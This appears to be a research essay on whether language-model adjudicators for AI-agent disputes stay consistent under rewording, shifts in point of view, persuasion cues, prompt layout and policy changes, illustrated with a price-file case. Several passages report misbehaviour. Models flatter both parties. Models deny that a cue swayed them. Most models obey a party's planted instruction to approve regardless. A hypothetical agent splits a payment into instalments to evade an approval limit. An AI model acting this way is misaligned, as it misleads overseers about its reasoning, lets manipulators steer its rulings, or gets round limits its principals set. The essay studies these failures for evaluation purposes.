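| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits fall largely within the noise, which ranged from about 4 to 13 percent. That comparison is a little generous to the models. Their floor counts a post whenever any of three runs on the same text disagreed, while the flip rate compares one new answer with the majority of those three. When disagreement is rare, a single rerun would depart from the majority only about a third as often as the floor suggests. GPT-4.1 exceeded its floor even on the original comparison. Small edits therefore probably do move some verdicts, though a few of the edits may not have been trivial. One removed the narrator's height and weight from a story about body image.

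The point-of-view effect is much too large to be noise. In almost 38 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Verdicts tended to move from blaming one person towards blaming everyone or no one. Across all the rewrites, 58 percent of flips changed whether the narrator was blamed at all.

"Point of view" covers two rewrites here, and only one changes the narrator. The third-person version, which called the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts. The other version kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" It still flipped 21.3 percent, so most of the effect can occur without changing the narrator. The jargon may lead models to give the forum's usual verdicts, which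 they have probably seen in training. Differences in the instructions may also have contributed, since the paper describes them as tailored to each format in one passage and as identical in another.

As in Huang's dilemmas, the flips were concentrated in close cases. Verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for verdicts that blamed no one. Models were also more likely to flip on posts where their verdicts had varied on the unchanged text.

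All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. Huang used models as recent as Claude Opus 5 but varied the answer format and kept the stories the same, so those results don't show whether newer models are less sensitive to the narrator.

Farzi, Dietz and Carton isolate the narrator's effect better, with a much smaller edit. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, they took arguments between Wikipedia editors that had ended in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me", leaving every message unchanged. Four models then judged whether an attack had occurred, who had made it, and whose behaviour was more problematic.

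The models blamed the attacker 66.7 percent of the time with usernames throughout, and 58.5 percent of the time when the attacker appeared as "Me". The drop was slightly larger, from 48.2 to 38.3 percent, when the researchers showed only the messages leading up to the attack. With the attack visible, the models' answers on whether an attack had occurred barely changed, from 75.8 to 75.0 percent. Even when a model correctly detected the attack, it was less inclined to blame "Me" for it. The label affected blame far more than the finding of fact, which is some reason to make an adjudicator record its findings before it rules.

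The effect varied greatly by model. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B became 18 to 20 points less likely to blame the attacker when they could see the attack, while GPT-4.1-mini became only 2 points less likely. Three of the four models were small, so the average probably overstates the effect on a stronger adjudicator.

Labelling an innocent editor "Me" seemed to improve the verdicts, mostly because a model that avoids blaming "Me" in a two-person argument has only the attacker left to blame. The gain was 13.1 points with two speakers and disappeared with six. The price-file dispute has two parties, so an adjudicator with this habit would look accurate whenever the victim brought the case, but would fail when the wrongdoer brought it first.

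### Loaded words and added pleas

Narration that implies a judgment, such as "raided" instead of "opened", can change models' rulings considerably. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote scenarios to stress different values while trying to keep the facts fixed. The scenarios included thousands of U.S. Supreme Court cases, in which the model had to rule for one party. On those cases, value-laden narration flipped 40 to 49 percent of the decisions of three small open models. Plain paraphrase flipped 19 to 25 percent, and more vivid phrasing had no more effect than paraphrase.

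Part of the gap arises because the slanted versions always pushed towards the option the model had first rejected, while the paraphrases pushed in no particular direction. I am more worried about whether the facts stayed the same.

In one of the paper's examples, a post with "harmful ideology" is reworded as either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". A careful reader could take these as different claims about the post, and some of the rulings may have flipped because of that difference.

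The persuasion cues that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added were cruder and had less effect, with 10.8 percent of verdicts flipping. The line "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. When narrators defended themselves with a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", that share also rose, by 1.9 points.

In one post, a man had tried to nudge his anxious girlfriend away from caffeinated tea. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When a statement defending himself replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong, three models switched to blaming him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

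These edits sometimes changed more than tone. In another post, the rewrite deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" when it added the self-defence, so the models may have reacted to the missing remorse. A third cue, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", adds a new fact, though that fact wouldn't matter under a rule that ignores character. The retailer's line that its agent acted "to protect customers" might not help the retailer either, but an average effect of two points is too small to predict any one case.

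### Siding with whoever asks

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the person it is answering, whatever the merits. In an adjudicator, its most damaging form would be agreeing with each party in turn. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite evidence of this from *ELEPHANT* (2025), in which Myra Cheng and colleagues gave models the opposing perspectives in conflicts from the same Reddit forum. The models affirmed both in nearly half of the cases. Farzi and colleagues cite another finding from Cheng's group, that models affirmed behaviour that human judges considered inappropriate in 42 percent of cases.

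If an adjudicator did this with the price file, it would tell the supplier "forbidden" and the retailer "permitted". Other firms deciding whether to trade with the retailer would then lack the single public answer that Hadfield and Weingast's argument requires.

Much of this agreeableness seems to come from the models' role as advisers. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent models the story without an instruction to judge it, verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, and 21 percent of the replies contained no verdict. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. Findings about chatbots that give personal advice therefore probably exaggerate how sycophantic a model would be as a formal adjudicator.

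Models also do not simply yield to the asker. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of models on choices such as which of two groups to save from death. Each choice was presented with no cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with a matching cue favouring the other. Cues included a stated preference ("I personally would prefer to save" one group), a claimed survey result, and a few sample answers.

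In the rescue task, the cues moved the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, while asking again without a cue moved them by 1.1 points. But 17.7 percent of the statistically significant shifts went against the cue. Many of these came from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which moved against the cue in about three quarters of its significant shifts. Claimed surveys and vague hearsay backfired most often. Backfiring depended heavily on the task, and almost none occurred in a set of everyday dilemmas.

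The mirrored cues also showed that, in roughly 40 percent of the rescue conditions where a model had seemed impartial, it was easier to sway in one direction than the other. A single test would miss this bias. A model judging an agent's conduct could likewise seem neutral when given bare accounts, yet be easier to persuade that an action was permitted than that it was forbidden.

Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78 percent of the backfire trials, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. An adjudicator's claim that it disregarded a party's plea is therefore weak evidence that it actually did so.

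Reasoning weakened the effect of stated preferences and emotional appeals but greatly strengthened the effect of sample answers. This is a problem for an adjudicator that learns from past rulings, because a party who chooses which rulings to attach could steer it. However, a forced choice between two groups of strangers has no agreed right answer, so letting the user's preference decide isn't obviously a mistake. There is less room for the user's preference when the adjudicator has a stated rule to apply.

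### The layout of the task

A ruling can also change when the wording of the case stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, and 22.8 percent of verdicts on unaltered posts changed. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent. On a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, verdicts from the structured layouts agreed with each other 67.6 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

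Moving the instructions changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude's, even though GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when judging the same prompt again. Repeating a case is therefore a poor way to learn whether a different layout would change the verdict.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that layout matters more than anything in the story. Their sample exaggerates the difference. It gave equal weight to four kinds of verdict, whereas in the full set more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those are by far the most stable. The layout figures therefore come from a harder mix of cases than the 7.5 and 24.3 percent. Even so, no party to a dispute would accept that the position of the instructions decided it.

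Even four models built to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, flipped 19.4 percent of their verdicts. Verdicts differed most between layouts on the cases where the models rechecked their conclusions most, probably because hard cases cause both.

### Remedies and what they remove

One possible remedy is to restate every account in the third person, with neutral names, before the adjudicator reads it. The Wikipedia experiment gives a rough idea of the benefit. Its neutral version called the attacker by username instead of "Me", which raised correct blame by 8.2 points on average. Rewriting a whole story is riskier, because third-person rewrites of the Reddit posts changed more verdicts than any other kind of rewrite, and the models' explanations of those verdicts used more confident language. Without a correct answer for each quarrel, nobody can tell whether the new verdicts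 were better.

A restatement can also delete evidence. When the retailer writes "our purchasing agent opened the price file", it concedes a fact it might have disputed. If this is restated as "the agent opened the file", the reader can't tell that the retailer admitted it. Similarly, the hedge "we believed we had access" could become "the agent had access". It would be safer to replace the names and loaded verbs but keep a record of who asserted what.

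Giving the adjudicator both parties' accounts at once should make it harder for it to affirm each party separately, but none of these experiments measured how much this helps. The Wikipedia arguments suggest that it has limits, because the label "Me" shifted the blame even though the transcripts contained both editors' own words. A neutral sender would therefore have to submit both accounts, preferably in both orders. A simple additional check is to submit the same account under each party's name and send the case to a human if the rulings differ.

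A summary of a hearing can omit information that the hearing added. If the adjudicator first merges the two accounts into a list of agreed facts, the list might omit the recall notice, which the retailer had received and the supplier had never seen, because only one side could vouch for it.

Judging under several framings works well when the answer format is the source of the bias. In Huang's notation, the sum p₊ + p₋ − 1 cancels the effect of the answer word and leaves an estimate of the model's actual view. Huang compared this estimate with a method in which the model gives its decision in its own words and a second model records it. The two agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.87. About 97.5 percent of the free-text replies chose a course of action, and two recording models never recorded opposite decisions for the same reply.

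This result is far better than the one from the bare Reddit stories, probably because Huang's prompt still set out two courses of action and asked for a decision. An adjudicator can answer in prose as long as the question is explicit.

Averaging a model's answers to opposite questions works only if the questions really are opposites. If neither side has any evidence, the correct answer is "no" to both "Has the retailer shown that the access was necessary?" and "Has the supplier shown that it was unnecessary?" An average would hide that neither side has proved its case, which under many rules decides who wins.

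Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, had models compare framings themselves. The model considers an alternative framing of the question, derives guidelines for a fair answer and revises its first response. Across eight models, this reduced the difference between framings by 92 percent on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. However, the questions gave too little information to answer, so "unknown" was always correct and greater caution alone would have improved the score. The same caution could lead an adjudicator to answer "unknown" even when it has a decisive access log.

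The remaining option is to change the model. Farzi and colleagues propose training it on several versions of one conversation and penalising any change of verdict that the evidence doesn't support, but they have not tested this. The training would need pairs of descriptions that state the same facts. Pairs like "unsafe for people" and "a contested idea" would train the model to ignore differences that a rule might make relevant.

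*Framing Matters* reports a tested method that consistently reduced flips. Earlier fixes, both in prompts and in the model's internal activations, had made sensitivity to framing worse. The method anchors decisions to a stable set of values and removes activation patterns linked to vividness and to how soon consequences will arrive. But a rule on necessity may depend on how soon a harm will arrive. The retailer's agent opened the price file eight minutes after the manufacturer sent the recall notice, and an adjudicator made less sensitive to urgency might treat that gap no differently from one of eight months.

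## Why a judge that never changes its ruling is also wrong

An adjudicator that answered "forbidden" to everything would have scored perfectly in most of the flip-rate experiments, because changes in verb, narrator or layout would never affect its ruling. But it would also rule against the retailer's agent in all six versions of the price-file case, including the one in which the supplier's own log shows that the supplier had given the agent access.

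A judge can have a flip rate of zero on wording-only changes even if it ignores the case altogether. Such a test detects only rulings that change when they shouldn't. To detect rulings that should change but don't, a tester needs a second set of pairs, in which a material fact changes and the correct ruling changes with it.

### Counting both errors

Suppose a tester prepares 200 pairs of descriptions. In 100 of them only the wording differs, so the ruling should stay the same. In the other 100 a material fact changes in a way that should reverse the ruling. Three invented judges then rule on every description:

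| Judge | Flips on wording-only pairs | Flips on material pairs | Spurious changes | Missed changes | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 8 | 85 | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| C | 30 | 95 | 30 | 5 | 35 |

B makes the fewest errors overall, but a tester would choose A after looking only at the wording-only pairs, or C after looking only at the material pairs.

Let S be the number of flips on the wording-only pairs and M the number on the material pairs. Then

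total errors = S + (100 − M) = 100 − (M − S)

The total number of errors depends only on the gap between the two flip rates, which is 0 for A, 77 for B and 65 for C. A judge that tosses a coin flips on about half of the pairs in each set, so its gap is also zero and it makes about 100 errors. A judge that ignores the case and says "forbidden" at random 95 percent of the time has the same gap and makes about as many errors. It flips on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5 percent of the pairs in both sets, so on the wording-only pairs it would look almost as steady as B.

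A model can therefore have a low flip rate because it leans strongly towards one verdict. This is a reason to be careful with the comparisons between models in the Reddit experiment, where the most common verdict was also the most stable.

The total can also miss wrong rulings. A judge that got every case backwards would never flip on the first set and always flip on the second, for a total of zero errors. The tester can fix this by counting a pair as correct only if both rulings are right. This takes little extra work, because she already had to work out what the rule requires in each version to build the material pairs.

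### What costs and noise do to the comparison

The totals above weight the two errors equally. If a missed change instead counts w times as much as a spurious one, the weighted totals are 100w for A, 8 + 15w for B and 30 + 5w for C. B and C tie when w is 2.2, and C is the better judge when w is higher. A beats B only when w is below 8/85, so a spurious change would have to count more than ten times as much as a missed one.

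No single value of w suits every dispute. If an adjudicator keeps a ruling of "forbidden" after seeing proof that the agent had access, an innocent firm loses trading partners. An adjudicator that still rules "permitted" after seeing that the supplier had withdrawn access lets a wrongdoer keep its trading partners. Changing a ruling without good reason may do less harm in a single case than wrongly keeping one, but it also makes it harder for other firms to predict the next ruling.

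How often each kind of change occurs matters in the same way. If the adjudicator judges 1,000 pairs that differ only in wording and 100 that differ materially, A still makes 100 errors, B makes 95 and C makes 305. If the ratio rises from ten to one to eleven to one, A makes the fewest. Such a ratio is plausible, because a party can always reword its account but can submit new evidence only if it exists.

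Accounting for the noise floor can also change how the judges rank. Suppose that, given the same description twice, B flips on 6 percent of the wording-only cases and C on 28 percent. The new wording then accounts for only about 2 flips per hundred in either judge, and most of C's 30 flips are due to chance. (C could be this noisy and still miss only 5 material changes if the wording-only pairs were mostly close cases and the material pairs moved from one clear case to another.) C's operator could take the majority of several rulings on each case, which removes much of the chance variation unless the model is almost evenly split. If this removed all the chance flips for both judges and they still missed the same number of material changes, C would make about 7 errors and B about 17. Until the operator does this, a ruling that flips by chance harms the losing party as much as one that flips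 because of wording.

### When the policy changes and the verdict stays

Researchers found this problem earlier in image classifiers. Most work on robustness tried to stop tiny changes to a picture from changing its label. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) drew attention to the opposite failure, excessive invariance, in which someone changes what the picture shows and the classifier's output stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) then showed that making a classifier more resistant to tiny changes can make it worse at noticing changes to what the picture shows.

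Language models that judge whether a request to a chatbot is safe have a similar weakness. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these judges, of which ten were general-purpose models and three were tuned for safety work. Each judge received a request and a written safety policy, and had to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

The researchers then changed the policy and kept the requests the same. Under one new policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, everything that touched a listed topic was unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find resources on self-harm. On a set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5 percent on average. Even if all of those changes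 were correct, the judges made at most a third of the changes that the policies required.

Two other results make it unlikely that the judges misunderstood the new policies. When Alloula and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, accuracy moved by no more than about 0.02, so the original policy had apparently added little to what the judges learned in training. The researchers also presented the same task as sorting prompts into classes "1" and "2", with the same definitions and no mention of safety. The judges then made more than twice as many changes, though still fewer than they should have. They could follow the new definitions reasonably well when the prompt didn't use the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

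A control with an absurd policy, under which only ball sports were unsafe, supports the same conclusion. Most judges classified every sample correctly. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, misclassified 15 to 45 percent of the genuinely dangerous requests unrelated to sport, which this policy counted as safe. Two of the three safety-specific judges also did poorly.

These experiments changed the rule and not the facts, so the errors are not strictly missed changes, but they do show how missed changes could arise. Alloula and colleagues split a judgment into working out what the request contains and applying the policy to it. These steps correspond respectively to m and r in the formula for an ideal ruling. An adjudicator might read the recall notice in the price-file case correctly, recognise an emergency, and still rule "forbidden" because the idea of unauthorised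 access it learned in training has no exception for necessity.

Judges do seem to use relevant new information when they get it. In one study, annotators from the company Alice.io wrote 194 English prompts around slang and events from after July 2024, which most of the models were unlikely to know. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' average F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and misses, by 0.06, or about 10 percent. Explaining an unrelated term did not noticeably lower the score. A judge should respond to new evidence this way, although the gain was uneven and one model, Qwen3, did slightly worse. Judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts whose words were rare in training text, so they probably rely on new information most where training gave them few firm assumptions.

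A company choosing a judge can't infer these traits from an ordinary benchmark. Judges that responded well to one new policy tended to respond well to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. But they weren't reliably the judges that made the most use of new information, or the ones that agreed most with human labels.

Developers may intend some of this rigidity. The developer of a safety filter doesn't want a user to switch it off by announcing that self-harm is now safe, and Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead. This defence is reasonable for a filter that protects one company's chatbot but less convincing for an adjudicator, which is supposed to apply the stated rule. If the adjudicator applies a rule from its training instead, the parties can't look that rule up or argue about what it requires.

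### A hardship story and a credit score

To measure both errors fairly, a tester has to make irrelevant and relevant changes to the same cases. Chun and Elkins (2026) did this in *The Paradox of Robustness* with nine invented cases from healthcare, finance and education. Each case had an explicit rule for deciding it, and eight models ruled on 162 versions of the cases.

In one case, an applicant wants to refinance a mortgage. The lender requires a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to deny. One version adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds a passage of nearly the same length on an unrelated topic, such as a botanical garden, because length alone might affect the decision. A third changes the score to 700, which makes approval the correct decision.

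The emotional stories had almost no effect. Chun and Elkins report the difference as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂ after transforming each:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The models' h was 0.003, which would be a shift of 0.15 percentage points if they approved half of the applicants after the neutral passage. For people, Chun and Elkins cite framing effects between 0.3 and 0.8, or 15 to 36 points from the same starting point. The human figures come from other experiments with other tasks, including 48 studies of jurors whom a judge had told to disregard inadmissible evidence, so "a hundred times smaller" is a loose comparison.

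Without the changed credit score, the result would mean little, because a model that denied every application would have an h of zero. The models passed this evidence-change control 82.2 percent of the time, so they were usually reading the case and applying the rule.

The control also deserves attention as a result in its own right. Chun and Elkins take 82.2 percent as confirmation that the models respond to legitimate evidence, which is fair. But a failure rate of 17.8 percent is high for cases with explicit rules, where the change in the evidence was supposed to settle the matter. If most of the failures were rulings that stayed put, these models resemble an invented judge with almost no spurious changes and 18 missed ones, and their larger problem is the one that fewer people measure. (The h figure also understates instability, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Chun and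 Elkins define a paired flip rate to catch those.)

They also checked whether the models ignored stories only because they had been ordered to. The effect stayed negligible without that order. It stayed small when the story appeared among the facts as the applicant's own statement, with a shift of 2.3 percent that chance could explain. But seven of the eight models complied with a blunt instruction to approve the application regardless. An adjudicator that ignores pleas may therefore still obey a party's command, so developers have to keep it from treating the parties' submissions as instructions.

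Chun and Elkins acknowledge that their setting was narrow. They wrote the stories so that nothing in them bore on the decision. Real stories are rarely so free of relevant facts, and a hardship story might reveal unstable finances that a lender is entitled to consider. The rules were also much firmer than one with an exception such as "unless doing so is necessary to prevent greater harm". When they added five immigration cases, where the law provides for exceptions, they found a detectable shift of 0.8 percentage points, well within the three points they had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

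Changing the point of view flipped about a quarter of verdicts on Reddit quarrels, where the models had no rule to apply. A written rule probably explains part of the difference between that result and this one, but it is unclear how much, because the two experiments used different models and changed different things.

### Federal judges and language models on the same cases

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran a comparable test on real judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave 32 U.S. federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case from an international tribunal, and the judges spent 55 minutes on briefs about a single, easily understandable issue of law. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision, and used legally irrelevant details to vary how sympathetic the defendant appeared. Each judge saw only one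 combination, so the experiment compares groups of judges and doesn't show any one judge changing a ruling.

The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant. The rates at which judges affirmed the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy questions but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics.

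In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, and the defendant's character did not. Law students had behaved the same way in an earlier run of the experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like the judges. According to their blog post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Claude drafted from the paper and they lightly edited, they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

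In a second experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a claim over a car accident. The accident had happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. This let the researchers compare a firm rule for choosing the law with an open-ended standard. They also varied which party attracted sympathy. After the judges had spent 50 minutes with the materials, the researchers found at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did.

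Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism*. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that the AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and no mistakes, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

| Case | Who ruled | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
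|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | 32 federal judges | None detectable | Affirmance rates 45 percent apart |
| War crimes appeal | GPT-4o | Strong | None |
| Car accident | 61 federal judges | Weak at best | None detectable |
| Car accident | GPT-5 | Followed the law every time | None |

The judges responded weakly to the law in both experiments, but they seemed softhearted only in the smaller one, which had 32 judges. The larger experiment therefore doesn't fully support the common retelling, which contrasts softhearted judges with a machine that strictly follows the law.

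### Mistakes or discretion

Posner and Saran note that the model behaved like law students, whom most people would consider unqualified to be judges. In his lecture Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He and Saran don't claim that following the law more accurately made the model a better judge. Experienced judges are presumably better at the job than students, perhaps partly because they have learned when to depart from doctrine. A model that never departs from doctrine would lack that skill.

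Calling a judge's departure from doctrine an error also assumes that the doctrine gave one correct answer. That assumption is reasonable under a firm rule, but less so under a standard such as the "most significant relationship" test, under which a judge weighs a case's links to each state. Two careful judges can weigh those links differently without either making a mistake.

The war crimes experiment is nevertheless poor evidence that judges use sympathy wisely. The appeal raised a question of law, and the answer didn't depend on whether the defendant was likeable. As a group, the judges behaved like an adjudicator that makes spurious changes. Their silence about the defendant makes this worse, because if any of them thought his character should count, they could have written that down and let a higher court consider whether they were right. They may not have known that his character influenced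 them.

Posner regards the gap between the reasons judges publish and how they really decide as a permanent feature of courts. He said that AI learns the "official story" of law from published opinions and never sees the real process. He may well be right, and that may be a reason to leave human courts as they are, but it is a weak reason to build the same gap into an adjudicator for AI agents. Firms deciding whether to trade with the retailer need to predict the adjudicator's rulings, and they can't do so if its stated reasons leave out what caused its decisions.

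The precedent is harder to assess because Spamann and Klöhn made it weak, and a judge can consider a weak precedent and reasonably decide against it. So the judges weren't necessarily wrong when their rulings didn't respond to it, and GPT-4o may have erred by deferring to it too much. Settling this requires an independent answer to what the law required in each version, which comparing the model with the judges can't provide.

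Newer work suggests that models have trouble exercising discretion even when asked to. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against the justice of the individual case, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict a judge's decision, reduced this tendency somewhat, although Posner and Saran had found that such prompts had no effect.

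Katz and Zamir found that supplying precedents had little effect on the models, but precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes case. Both findings may be right, since the cases and designs differ, but "formalist" evidently doesn't describe one fixed trait.

The safety judges present a similar tension because they barely responded to a new policy. This is probably because "follow the law" and "decide justly" are both familiar instructions, while "any mention of self-harm is safe" contradicts what developers trained the models to do. For an adjudicator, this suggests writing any discretion into the rule as an exception with conditions, since a general request to be fair might make the model drop the rule altogether.

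### The case for rigidity

A judge that considers only a few easily checked facts is easier to defend than one that forbids everything. In the price-file case, such a judge would check the access log for a valid entry and ignore arguments about recalls, emergencies or good purposes.

If an adjudicator never changed its ruling, every firm could know the ruling before its agent acted. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers need this shared knowledge. The adjudicator would also treat rich and poor parties alike. Once a rule has exceptions, those who can afford to argue for them get more of them, and judges have more room to follow their own preferences. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023) records that critics of modern American choice-of-law doctrine, such as Brilmayer, predict that open-ended standards will let judges decide disputes in biased ways. Klerman and Spamann's experiment gives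 this prediction little support, since the firm rule constrained the judges hardly more than the standard did. An adjudicator that actually followed firm rules would give less reason to worry about bias than those judges did.

The most serious argument concerns clever pleading, and it is stronger for AI agents than for people. A human litigant who rewrites a complaint ten times pays a lawyer ten times. An agent can do it in seconds. Take judge B, which changes its ruling on 8 percent of wording-only re-descriptions, and suppose that each attempt has an independent 8 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

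1 − 0.92ⁿ

which is 57 percent for ten attempts and 98 percent for fifty. Real attempts are not independent. Flips cluster in close cases, so rewording would do nothing for some parties and would work faster than this for others. But the close cases are the ones that people dispute, and a party that may keep trying can turn a respectable error rate into a near-certain win.

Judge A's rulings are predictable, but they give an agent no reason to behave well. If opening the file is forbidden with or without the supplier's permission, an agent gains nothing by asking for it. Under such a judge, the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model would also boycott sellers who had done nothing that anyone considered wrong, and would soon stop following the judge's classifications.

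Equal treatment isn't an argument for A either, because the agent with access and the agent without it get the same verdict even though they are different cases under the rule. Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens objected to North Carolina's mandatory death sentence on similar grounds in *Woodson*.

Judge A is easy to manipulate. A supplier that wants a competitor's agent condemned only has to file a complaint, because it knows the verdict in advance. The judge with the short list of facts is much better, but parties can still choose which acts to report, and they have a strong incentive to dispute the log.

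A limit on rehearings deals with repeated pleading more directly. The adjudicator could refuse to rule again unless a party brings new evidence, which would stop the tenth rewording of a plea but still admit the access log. This rule depends heavily on how well the adjudicator decides what counts as new evidence. If it decides badly, it would only be making its errors at an earlier stage.

### Which changes should leave a ruling alone

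The requirement that a ruling be invariant is incomplete until someone states which changes should not affect it. The rule being applied determines which changes those are, whereas for an image classifier the answer usually depends on what people see in the picture.

So a community that wants rigid rulings can adopt a rule under which few facts affect the ruling. Under strict liability, a judge who ignores the grocer's faulty thermometer is applying the rule correctly. But a judge who ignores an exception written into the rule has in effect replaced the rule, and firms that relied on the exception can't know beforehand that it won't be applied.

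Suppose that an adjudicator has ruled "forbidden" on the bare account of the price-file case. What it should do next depends on which of three rules applies:

| What the new description adds | No access without authorisation, unless necessary to prevent greater harm | No access without authorisation | No access at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Raided" in place of "opened" | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| A log entry showing valid access | Reverse | Reverse | Keep |
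| The recall notice and the agent's task record | Reverse | Keep | Keep |
| The news that an adverse ruling would bankrupt the agent's developer | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Judge A is right in every row under the third rule. It makes one missed change under the second and two under the first.

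## Re-descriptions that are neither new facts nor mere wording

Suppose the supplier and the retailer stop arguing about what happened and sign a joint record of the price-file case. They agree that nobody had authorised the access, and that the agent opened the file to check lot numbers against the recall notice. They also agree that at 9:00 that morning the agent had deleted the retailer's own list of lot numbers to free up storage, which is why the supplier's file was the only list the agent could reach that afternoon.

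The retailer's summary of this record begins at 14:02 with the recall notice, while the supplier's begins at 9:00, when an agent deleted a list it would soon need. Both summaries are accurate, and neither party disputes the other's. But an adjudicator that starts at 14:02 will probably find that the access was necessary, while one that starts at 9:00 may find that the agent itself created the need for it.

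This doesn't fit neatly as either a wording-only change or a material change, because both definitions assume that the judge can list the material facts before ruling, and here the parties disagree about what belongs on the list. Whether the deletion is material depends on how far back the rule requires the judge to look, and a rule that allows access "necessary to prevent greater harm" doesn't specify that.

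Mark Kelman, a law professor at Stanford, argued that criminal law is full of such choices. *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law* (Kelman, 1981) divides legal argument into two phases. In the first, which Kelman calls *interpretive construction*, lawyers construe the situation, for example by settling when the story begins, how many events it contains and how broadly to describe what the defendant meant to do. In the second, they apply rules and precedents to the result. Kelman complains that the first phase often decides the case and that lawyers give no reasons for it, because they don't notice they are doing it.

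### Where the story begins and ends

Kelman compares two decisions about the principle that nobody is guilty of a crime without a voluntary act. In *People v. Decina*, a man with epilepsy had a seizure while driving, and his car struck and killed several people. Nothing he did during the seizure was voluntary, but the New York court held him responsible because he had chosen to drive knowing he might have one. In *Martin v. State*, police officers arrested a drunk man at home and took him onto a public highway, where he swore loudly. An Alabama court reversed his conviction for public drunkenness because he had not gone onto the highway voluntarily.

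The New York court looked back to when Decina started to drive. If the Alabama court had looked back in the same way, it might have found a voluntary act too. The opinion doesn't explain why the police came, but suppose Martin had been beating his wife. An arrest would then have been quite predictable, and Kelman thinks it would have been more likely than a seizure on a given drive.

He makes a similar point about strict liability. The grocer with the faulty thermometer seems helpless if we consider only the moment he sells the warm milk, but less so if we include the previous month, when he could have bought a second thermometer.

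Where the story ends can matter too. Many legal systems excuse someone who abandons an attempted crime before completing it. Kelman observes that an embezzler who returns the money before the owner misses it has undone just as much harm but is still guilty of embezzlement.

Even for a single act, it can be unclear when the act ends. *Time-Frames, Voluntary Acts, and Strict Liability* (Husak and McLaughlin, 1993) mentions a long-running puzzle about a woman who shoots a man. Philosophers disagree about whether the killing happens when she squeezes the trigger, when he dies or over the whole interval. The same problem could arise with an AI agent. Suppose its authority to spend expires at midnight, it orders a transfer at 23:50, and the bank moves the money at 00:05. An accurate description could say that the agent "ordered the transfer while it had authority" or that the money "moved after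 the agent's authority had expired".

### One act or several

Suppose a company forbids its agent to make any payment above $1,000 without human approval. The agent buys a machine for $9,000 and pays for it in ten instalments of $900, one minute apart. The agent has followed the rule if these count as ten payments, but has broken it if they count as one payment in ten parts.

Kelman's main example is a person who carelessly believes that a stranger is about to kill him and shoots the stranger dead. This can be described as one event, a careless killing, or as two, a careless judgment followed by an intentional killing, which sounds much worse. The Model Penal Code takes the more lenient view and treats the shooting as negligent homicide.

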